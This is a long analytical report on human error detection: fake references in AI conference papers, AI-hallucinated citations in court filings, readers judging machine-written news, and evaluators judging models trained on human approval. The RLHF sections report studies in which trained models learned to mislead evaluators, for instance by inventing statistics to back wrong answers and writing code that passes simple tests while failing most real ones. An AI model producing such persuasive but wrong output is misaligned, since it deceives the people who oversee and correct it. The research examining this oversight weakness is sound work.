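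GPTZero, the company that published the list, sells a citation checker. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that ICLR, another AI conference, hired GPTZero to screen submissions after the company found similar fakes there. This gives GPTZero a commercial reason to report a high count. It also uses a wider definition of a fabricated reference than the two audits. For example, one of its entries is a real article about a web-browsing system, credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith". But GPTZero published all 100 entries, so anyone can check them.

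The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. For example, an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference. That is a fair defence of the papers, but it does not excuse the reviewers' failure to catch the wrong references.

Some of the fabricated references in NeurIPS papers were implausible. One paper cited works by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another gave preprint numbers that ended in "XXXX". Readers could suspect these without checking a database, so the reviewers probably didn't read that part of the reference list, or read it too quickly to notice.

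All these counts show how many fakes got through, but not what share reviewers caught, because a reference removed before publication does not appear in the published paper. The fake that the editor found in Topaz's manuscript, for example, could not have appeared in his audit. A rise in published fakes could mean that reviewers have become less careful, or that they are catching the same share of a much larger number.

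### Why three reviewers are not three times as good

Suppose each reviewer independently catches one third of the fake references, about the share of faulty drafts that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught. One reviewer would miss two thirds of the fakes, and three reviewers together would miss (2/3)³, or about 30%. It would take eight reviewers to bring the share missed below 5%.

On those assumptions, the 100 fake references published at NeurIPS would be what was left of about 340 after review. If each reviewer caught only one fake in twenty, the starting number would be about 117. The published count is compatible with either, so it can't be used to judge how well the reviewers did.

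Real reviewers also tend to miss the same things. If half the fakes are clumsy and each reviewer catches two thirds of them, while the other half are so plausible that no reviewer catches any, each reviewer still catches a third overall. Three reviewers together would miss about 52%, because adding reviewers doesn't help with the plausible half.

Reviewers would miss more fabricated references if each assumed that another had checked. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. If that belief halved each reviewer's catch rate, to one in six, three reviewers would together miss about 58%, not much less than the 67% that a single reviewer working at full effort would miss. The audits did not measure whether reviewers think this way, but someone short of time could easily assume that the author has read the cited paper and that the editor has a tool for checking references.

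Zhao and colleagues found far lower rates of hallucinated citations in papers by larger teams than in those by one or a few authors. Co-authors may catch each other's false citations, but larger teams may also be more experienced or less inclined to ask a chatbot for references, so the finding is weak evidence that extra readers help.

Senior people do not necessarily check references either. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* mentions an editorial whose authors included editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors.

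One person assigned to look up every reference would probably catch more invented ones than three or four reviewers who each glance at the list. Topaz and colleagues recommend automated checks before peer review, though a person would still need to deal with the false alarms.

### Court filings, where somebody wants to find the error

Lawyers have more reason to check their opponents' citations than scientists have to check the references in a paper they read. A scientist who misses one fake reference usually loses nothing, but a lawyer who shows that the other side cited a nonexistent decision removes support for its argument and embarrasses whoever cited it.

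Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered fake citations in their filing. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) advises lawyers to check the other side's citations as well as their own.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers then submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000 in June 2023. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that opposing counsel in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations.

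Opposing lawyers also miss fabricated citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which opposing counsel learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had ordered the lawyer responsible to explain them. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court urged both sides to be more diligent about reporting such errors.

In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer after finding seven quotations in a brief that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already caught other false quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. He or she relied on the clerk's check of the first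 draft, though the clerk had never seen the revised one.

It is unclear how often opposing counsel finds the errors before the court does. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified errors in a lawyer's filing, but she does not report how many each identified. Half of the law firms in her sample were solo practices, where lawyers have fewer colleagues to read a draft before it is filed.

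Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps the main public list of such cases. According to Vaquill, a legal-data company, the list had 1,455 entries in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A separate British list, which also includes suspected and disputed cases, reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers.

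A filing normally joins Charlotin's list only after a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so he counts fakes that somebody caught. The reference audits count fakes that got through, and neither kind of count gives the share caught. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

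False citations do not always come from AI. In a New Jersey case that Above the Law (2026) describes, the court and defence counsel both spotted citations and quotations attributed to the wrong cases. After months of investigation, the judge concluded that nobody had used generative AI and that a paralegal had been drafting the brief.

Newer models still produce false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025. The share of case citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and lesser-known ones, which take longer to verify.

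Liu and colleagues note that if the person filing doesn't check the references, opposing counsel, law clerks and judges have to. This depends on the opponent having the means to check as well as the motive. People without lawyers usually lack access to commercial legal databases, and they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

Judges' own orders have contained AI errors too. In 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in an opinion that misstated case outcomes and included nonexistent quotations. He later said that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, according to Bloomberg Law. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an error-ridden ruling that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges withdrew their opinions after litigants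 pointed out the errors.

In the New Jersey case, a lawyer for the company whose motion the judge had denied sent the letter that exposed the errors. *Fake Quotes and Factual Errors* (2025) reports that the company was not asking the judge to reconsider. Still, a lawyer who has just lost has good reason to read the opinion closely and to know whether the cases in it came out the way the judge described.

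## Readers judging news written by language models

Someone reading the news on a phone usually judges a story from the text alone. Readers seldom gain anything by checking a story, whereas a lawyer who looks up a doubtful citation may benefit. Researchers study these readers by showing them short news texts and asking whether each is true, or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked visitors to their website, JudgeGPT, to judge separately whether news fragments were written by a machine and whether they were fake. Visitors rated each fragment on one slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and another from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", and used a third to record how well they knew the topic. Six language models wrote the machine fragments: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and three much smaller models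 that anyone can download. The human-written fragments came from news outlets and databases of known misinformation. The 1,054 participants, most of them European and university-educated, made 2,318 judgments.

Participants used a slider to rate whether a human or a machine had written each news fragment, and they gave machine-written and human-written fragments nearly the same average rating. The averages for the six models all fell between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the participant had no idea. Participants found GPT-4o no harder to recognise than a small downloadable model. Authenticity ratings for machine-written and human-written news also overlapped almost completely, so participants found the two about equally genuine.

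The authenticity ratings don't show whether people can spot false news, because Loth and colleagues compared machine-written fragments with human-written ones, not true ones with false ones. If both sets contained the same share of false stories, a reader who judged every story correctly would also give the two sets the same average rating. The paper reports no averages for true and false fragments, so it doesn't show how many false stories the participants believed.

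### How much 2,318 judgments can show

Machines wrote about 98% of the fragments, so only about 46 of the judgments can have been about human writing. The paper reports a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups, which would be right if the groups were equal in size. With groups this unequal, the same test result corresponds to a difference of about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.42. The study therefore makes it unlikely that readers easily recognise machine prose, but they may have a modest ability to do so.

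The imbalance also makes accuracy hard to interpret. A participant who answered "machine" every time would be right about 98% of the time. Loth and colleagues report that "domain expertise" predicts accuracy, with a correlation of 0.35 for authorship and 0.29 for authenticity. They measured expertise with a single question about how familiar people were with fake news. If this familiarity makes people suspicious, they would answer "machine" more often and score higher on authorship without being any better at telling the texts apart. The same could be true of authenticity if most of the fragments were false, but Loth and colleagues don't report what share were false.

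The scoring may add to the problem. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which reports on 504 participants from the same website, counted every slider rating of 0.5 or above as one kind of answer. According to an earlier paper about the site, 0.5 is also the value recorded when a participant leaves the slider alone. If the site still works that way, some of the ratings counted as that kind of answer may come from participants who never moved the slider.

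The reported numbers of judgments are also inconsistent. According to the paper, each participant judged at least five fragments, and the median was 12. But 1,054 people judging five fragments each would make 5,270 judgments, more than twice the reported total, which averages 2.2 per person. Either one of these figures is wrong or they describe different sets of people.

Each participant made only two judgments, too few to estimate an individual's sensitivity. Loth and colleagues sorted participants into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. But someone could land in either group because of the particular fragments they saw, so the two groups may not have used different criteria.

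The evidence on fatigue has a similar weakness. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". But the paper reports that three quarters of participants judged no more than 22 fragments, so the decline depends on a minority who chose to keep going. The increase in "fake" answers also means that participants had a lower criterion for calling a fragment fake, so tired readers may have become worse at telling the fragments apart or only more suspicious.

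The earlier paper, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), analysed 918 judgments from 154 participants. Participants rated GPT-4's text as far more human than any other model's, with an average of 0.20 on a scale where 0 meant definitely human. The next model averaged 0.44. GPT-4 no longer stood out in the larger dataset, so the small sample probably explains its lead.

The correlations for fake-news familiarity, however, match to two decimal places in the two papers, as does a weak correlation for political extremity (−0.10). *Can Humans Tell?* reports the political correlation as non-significant (p = 0.12), but a correlation of that size among 1,054 people would be clearly significant. It therefore seems safer to treat all three correlations as results from a much smaller group. For 154 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.35 runs from about 0.20 to 0.48, so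 the link with familiarity would still be there, whatever explains it.

### True and false news written by people

The evidence on whether people can tell true news from false is much better for news written by humans. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated the accuracy of news items, nearly all of which had actually circulated. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated true items about 0.60 on average and false ones about 0.36.

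This difference in ratings, or discernment, was 1.12 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true item would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. People rated true news higher in 298 of the 303 comparisons. Pfänder and Altay had every individual rating for 42,074 participants, and about 80% of them rated true items higher on average.

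People erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. On average, they rated true items 0.40 below a perfect rating and false items 0.36 above one. The overall tendency towards doubt was 0.32 standard deviations, but only 59% of individuals leaned that way, while 35% leaned towards believing false news.

This lean towards doubt may depend on how researchers choose false stories. Most of the studies took them from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which may favour stories that already look suspicious. Three American studies instead collected headlines as news outlets published them and had participants and fact-checkers or researchers rate them. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false and erred towards belief. A wrong date in an otherwise sober AI-written report is arguably closer to these fresh headlines than to a well-known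 hoax, so Pfänder and Altay's average may overstate how well readers catch such errors.

Being asked about accuracy probably helps too. Someone scrolling through a feed has no slider to remind them that a story might be false.

People were much more sceptical of news that went against their own political side, whether it was true or false, but there was no significant difference in how well they told true from false. Some groups besides older adults seem to be better at telling the two apart. *Educated but easily fooled?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a meta-analysis of 31 American studies in which Democrats and people with stronger analytical skills did better. Education made no significant difference.

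### False claims from GPT-3 and later models

In an early study, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale and colleagues (2023) showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets written by Twitter users and by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They asked participants whether each tweet was true and who had written it. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. Their score for recognizing false tweets as false was 0.92 when people had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had.

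If these scores are read as proportions, participants missed about 8 in 100 false tweets written by people and 11 in 100 written by GPT-3. The difference was statistically significant but small. Participants recognised most of GPT-3's false tweets as false without knowing that a machine had written them.

Later models could not have made authorship much harder for ordinary readers to judge. The clearer change is that a small, freely downloadable model can now produce news that readers don't recognise as machine-written, if the similar ratings for Loth and colleagues' six models are right. Anyone who wants to publish false stories in bulk therefore needs an expensive system less.

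In a training experiment reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the 155 American adults who received no training could often tell true claims from false ones written by GPT-4o. They rated how believable short claims were from 1 to 7, giving true claims an average of 5.08 and false ones 3.03. A participant would rank a random true claim above a random false one about 76% of the time. This is close to the 79% for ordinary news, though the materials and scales differ too much for the gap to be meaningful.

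GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may write more convincing falsehoods. The claims were also short, typically 17 to 19 words, so these ratings, like ratings of headlines, may not apply to long articles.

### Why recognising AI prose is a different skill

Some people are extremely good at recognising AI writing, but others can barely tell it from human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to read English non-fiction articles, half by journalists and half by language models writing under the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles but also called 52% of the human ones AI. This gives a d′ of about 0.13, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. These readers still rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

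The other five often used language models for writing or editing. They recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled 4% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 3.2. Across all 300 articles in the study, their majority vote was wrong once. Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them which answers were correct.

Five people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, especially since Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done very well. Even these five had weaknesses. One relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, and caught only 80% of articles by Claude, a rival model, while wrongly flagging 30% of the human-written ones. Another took informality as a sign of human writing and caught only five of 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model.

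In a larger and more varied group, average accuracy was much closer to chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by models. Participants were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly toward answering "human". Without that tendency, 59% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 0.46. Practice during the study made almost no difference. Because half the texts came from people, this study gives a better estimate of lay skill than the JudgeGPT study.

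The successful readers in Russell and colleagues' study looked for stock words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", predictable sentence patterns, and endings full of vague optimism. None of these cues shows whether a statement is true. Changing an election's date from May to March, for example, makes an article false without affecting any of them.

Recognising which articles AI wrote helps readers spot false ones only if AI and human articles differ in how often they are false. Suppose AI wrote half of 1,000 articles, and 10% of each half are false. A reader who recognises every AI article and treats only those as false catches 50 of the 100 false articles but also rejects 450 of the 900 true ones. Because she rejects half of each, her d′, which measures how well she tells false articles from true ones, is zero.

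A reader who rejects every AI article and believes every human one does better when the AI articles are false more often. If she reads 500 of each, and 20% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones are false, she catches 100 of the 125 false articles. But she also rejects 400 true articles and misses all 25 false ones written by people.

People who use language models every day may learn what the models tend to get wrong as well as how they sound. A journalist who has seen a chatbot invent quotations, for example, might start checking the quotations it gives. Russell and colleagues did not ask their readers to judge whether what they read was true, so their results don't show whether the five were also better at spotting false claims.

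### Doubting health advice but still passing it on

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment with 99 Polish students, measuring whether they believed a dialogue, who they thought wrote it and how willing they were to share it. Each student was randomly given one of three dialogues in which someone asks about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all three in the same format and to the same length. One was scientifically accurate. Another included the claims that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third included the claim that contracting muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign the brain's pathways.

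Students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73, and the extreme one 3.36. The accurate dialogue scored more than one standard deviation above each of the others, roughly the same gap that Pfänder and Altay found for news. The two pseudoscientific dialogues did not differ significantly, even though imaginary muscle fields are easier to dismiss than the claim about therapy, which is arguably more dangerous because a depressed reader might act on it.

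Students' guesses about the author made no difference to their credibility ratings. About 62% said that an AI was involved, and they rated credibility at 4.11 on average, compared with 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human. This doesn't show that labeling the author as AI would have no effect, because a student's guess is weaker than being told.

Students also said how likely they would be to share the dialogue with someone seeking similar advice. Their answers did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.19), although their credibility ratings did, possibly because people share things for reasons other than believing them, such as wanting to help a friend or start a conversation. In terms of Blanchard and colleagues' three steps, these students were sceptical, but this may not have changed what they would do.

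The sharing result is weak evidence, though. With 33 students in each group, a comparison of two groups has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, although the paper puts the chance above 80%. The study could therefore have missed a noticeable drop in willingness to share. It also asked students to imagine a friend who wanted advice, and didn't record what they actually shared. Each level of accuracy had only one dialogue, so other features of the text could also have affected the answers.

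Rządeczka and colleagues focused on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one's own views may be wrong. Students who scored higher on it gave the pseudoscientific dialogues lower ratings but rated the accurate dialogue about the same as other students did. This pattern would suggest that they were better at telling accurate dialogues from pseudoscientific ones, rather than more suspicious in general. One analysis supported it, but a direct comparison of the correlations between humility and ratings for the accurate and extreme dialogues was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), and each student judged only one dialogue.

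### Teaching people the tricks of misinformation

Guo and colleagues tested whether people judge false claims better after learning how misinformation persuades. They used GPT-4o and human coders to catalogue persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Common strategies included appealing to expert authority, appealing to emotion and distorting real information. They used the catalogue to write a briefing that described 13 groups of strategies and included three practice claims with feedback. The full version added a reminder that using a persuasive technique does not make a claim false.

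In July 2026, 749 American adults received this briefing, one of three variations on it, or no briefing. Each then rated 13 false claims written by GPT-4o and seven true claims that Guo and colleagues had compiled from news outlets and official sources.

| Human participants | No briefing | Full briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true claims (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| Average rating of false claims | 3.03 | 2.80 |
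| Gap between them | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Chance of ranking a true claim above a false one | 76% | 80% |

The gap widened by 0.23 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.58, so the experiment did not establish an average benefit. The rise from 76% to 80%, which is closer to a measure of sensitivity, was just significant (p = 0.047). Guo and colleagues had reasonably excluded three people who entered through a leaked link with made-up identification numbers, but the rise was not significant when those three were included (p = 0.20).

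The briefing seemed to help more with topics that participants said they did not know. On those topics, the gap widened by 0.42 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar topics. Guo and colleagues had planned to test whether the benefit depended on familiarity, and found that it did. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so it could have influenced which topics they called unfamiliar.

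Participants' ratings of true claims stayed the same, and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about 0.22 points. If participants had simply become more suspicious, these ratings should have fallen too. The evidence therefore suggests that they got better at telling true claims from false ones on unfamiliar topics, though it doesn't show that they improved overall. The *Bad News* game, by contrast, mostly made players more likely to answer "false".

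It is less clear whether the strategies themselves caused the improvement. Participants who received the full briefing named a strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% without it. They also spent longer on the study. About 15% of people assigned to the strategy briefings dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more patient. A much shorter intervention, asking people to consider whether a claim was accurate, produced no significant improvement.

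Other research on this kind of training has had mixed results. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found it made people better at telling true information from false, and a trial in which lessons on emotionally manipulative language helped only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy.

The playbook paper reports its largest gains for simulated readers. Guo and colleagues instructed a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer as 50 different Americans, using profiles based on survey responses. The full briefing widened the simulated readers' gap between true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points, a gain more than five times the average in people. But that only brought them to about the same level as real participants with no briefing, whose gap was 2.05.

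One likely reason is that the claims were about events after the model's training data ended. The human participants had lived through those events, so the model knew less than they did and had more room to improve. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got worse when the briefing left out the reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood. Its ratings of true claims fell, but its ratings of false claims did not. Guo and colleagues found no such harm in people who received the same briefing.

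## Evaluators judging answers from models trained on human approval

Companies that build language models pay evaluators to judge what the models write, then train the models on those judgments. If the evaluators overlook a certain kind of error, the model may learn to make it more often.

Developers usually train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. First, people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to read every practice answer would cost too much. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to give high-scoring answers more often.

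Nothing in these steps checks whether an answer is true, apart from the people who rated it. If p is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of correct answers that raters reject (their false-alarm rate) and m the share of wrong answers that they accept (their miss rate), then

approval = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 65% of all answers. Approval would rise to 75% if the model got 70% of its answers right, or if it still got only half right but its errors became harder to spot and raters approved 60% of them. A reward model that has learned only what raters approve of can't distinguish these two changes.

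### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but three minutes was too short to read all of it. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

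Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests for the problem. This was a fair substitute for evaluators who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and it predicted their verdicts better than actual correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49).

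| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers missed, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

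Wen and colleagues call the rate in the last column the "false positive rate", but in this report's terms it is a miss rate. They calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, so the extra approval went almost entirely to wrong answers. A company that tracked only approval would have concluded each time that the model had improved. In one reading setup, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

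The changes in approvals and errors can also be used to separate misses from false alarms. If correctness stays the same, each extra miss adds one approval and one error, while each extra false alarm adds an error but removes an approval. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the additional errors were misses and the number of false alarms hardly changed. If evaluators had only become more trusting, they would have raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity must therefore have fallen, because wrong programs looked more like right ones than before. By the same arithmetic, false alarms fell by only about one answer in 100 in the reading setup with general preferences, and rose by about five in 100 in the other reading setup.

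The evaluators worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But many of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. It was also harder to read, and there was no obvious place to look for the fault.

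The reading model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. When asked about the effects of free access to academic journals, it chose the wrong answer and supported it with economic statistics it had made up. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that basing rewards on flawed judgment makes errors more persuasive, and that further training alone does not.

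### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that Wen and colleagues' results may come largely from mistakes in the training software, which cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance to learn which answer is correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

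The researchers then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With ordinary access to the text, the model could earn a higher reward by answering correctly.

In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues point out that other developers also shorten texts to save computing power. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Their reply is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker defence of training a language model to answer questions about text it can't see, which most developers would try to avoid.

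Missing text doesn't fully explain the original result, though. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The older model, or the way it answered, may have mattered too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

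The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that RLHF can make errors harder to catch. The reading result still shows that people will accept most wrong answers from a model that argues well, though ordinary training may not produce such a model.

### What users think a model knows

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can measure its confidence in an answer even when the text expresses no doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who saw only the answer and the model's explanation. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

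In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' ratings were higher for the correct answer 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the ratings follow bell curves, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for people. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not include.

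Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because they reasonably expected more typical questions. Steyvers and colleagues had chosen many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Most participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, and those who judged the trivia answers were told not to look them up. The experiment measures how much a layperson can tell from an explanation, which may be much less than an expert could find out by checking.

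In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some answers had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with none least. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with none (57%). In signal-detection terms, longer explanations raised the criterion for doubting an answer and left sensitivity about the same.

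People were less confident in an answer when it included "I am not sure." Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and there people's ratings tracked correctness better. They selected these cases from existing data, so nobody used a system that adjusted its wording to its confidence. The matched wording also did not help participants answer more questions correctly themselves, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you which alternative is right.

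### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of "error verifiability", which is how well a model's justifications help people separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing any justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers the rater missed, wrong answers the rater caught, right answers the rater flagged and right answers the rater accepted. Raters then judge the answers with the justification, and the researchers calculate the share of correct judgments, v, in each group. The overall score is the average of the four:

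v_bal = ¼ (v_missed + v_caught + v_flagged + v_accepted)

Unlike overall accuracy, this measure does not reward a rater for accepting every answer. A rater who does so scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as random guessing. A score of 1 means that raters with the justification always judge answers correctly.

In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when the answer came without a justification and 80.9% when it came with one. Each student made eight judgments of each kind, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152 and may well be chance. The result does suggest that the justifications did little to help students who could work out the problem themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, so the students had more reason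 to be suspicious than someone using a good model would.

All of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons between models rely on AI raters, whose agreement with the students was moderate (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training made the models far more accurate but left verifiability about the same or slightly lower, and the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. On a set of school arithmetic problems, training one model on preferences between answers reduced the share of previously missed errors that raters caught with the justification from 72% to 60%. This drop resembles the one Wen and colleagues found, but such preferences can come from people or from another AI, so it is not direct evidence about training on human approval.

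Accurate models may also score low because they get the easy questions right. Their remaining errors are on hard questions, where raters would struggle regardless of the justification. Sorting answers by whether a rater could judge them unaided removes some of this problem, but probably not all.

Rewriting the justifications in simpler or more structured language did not reliably help, and it made results worse on school arithmetic. Adding new information helped. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the justification with several other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

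Making a model sound unsure when its internal confidence was low brought almost no benefit, unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' analysis. One reason may be that they chose questions spread evenly across levels of confidence, which makes confidence a more useful guide than it is for ordinary questions. AI raters may also react to "I am not sure" differently from people.

### Written critiques from another model

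Developers might also train a model to find errors and show its comments to the evaluator. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI built such a model, CriticGPT, to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

CriticGPT was trained with RLHF, so it could in principle have learned to write critiques that merely sounded convincing. To guard against this, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code and describe them. The same programmers then rated critiques of that code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

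The human baseline was a group of contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring model errors, raters preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases.

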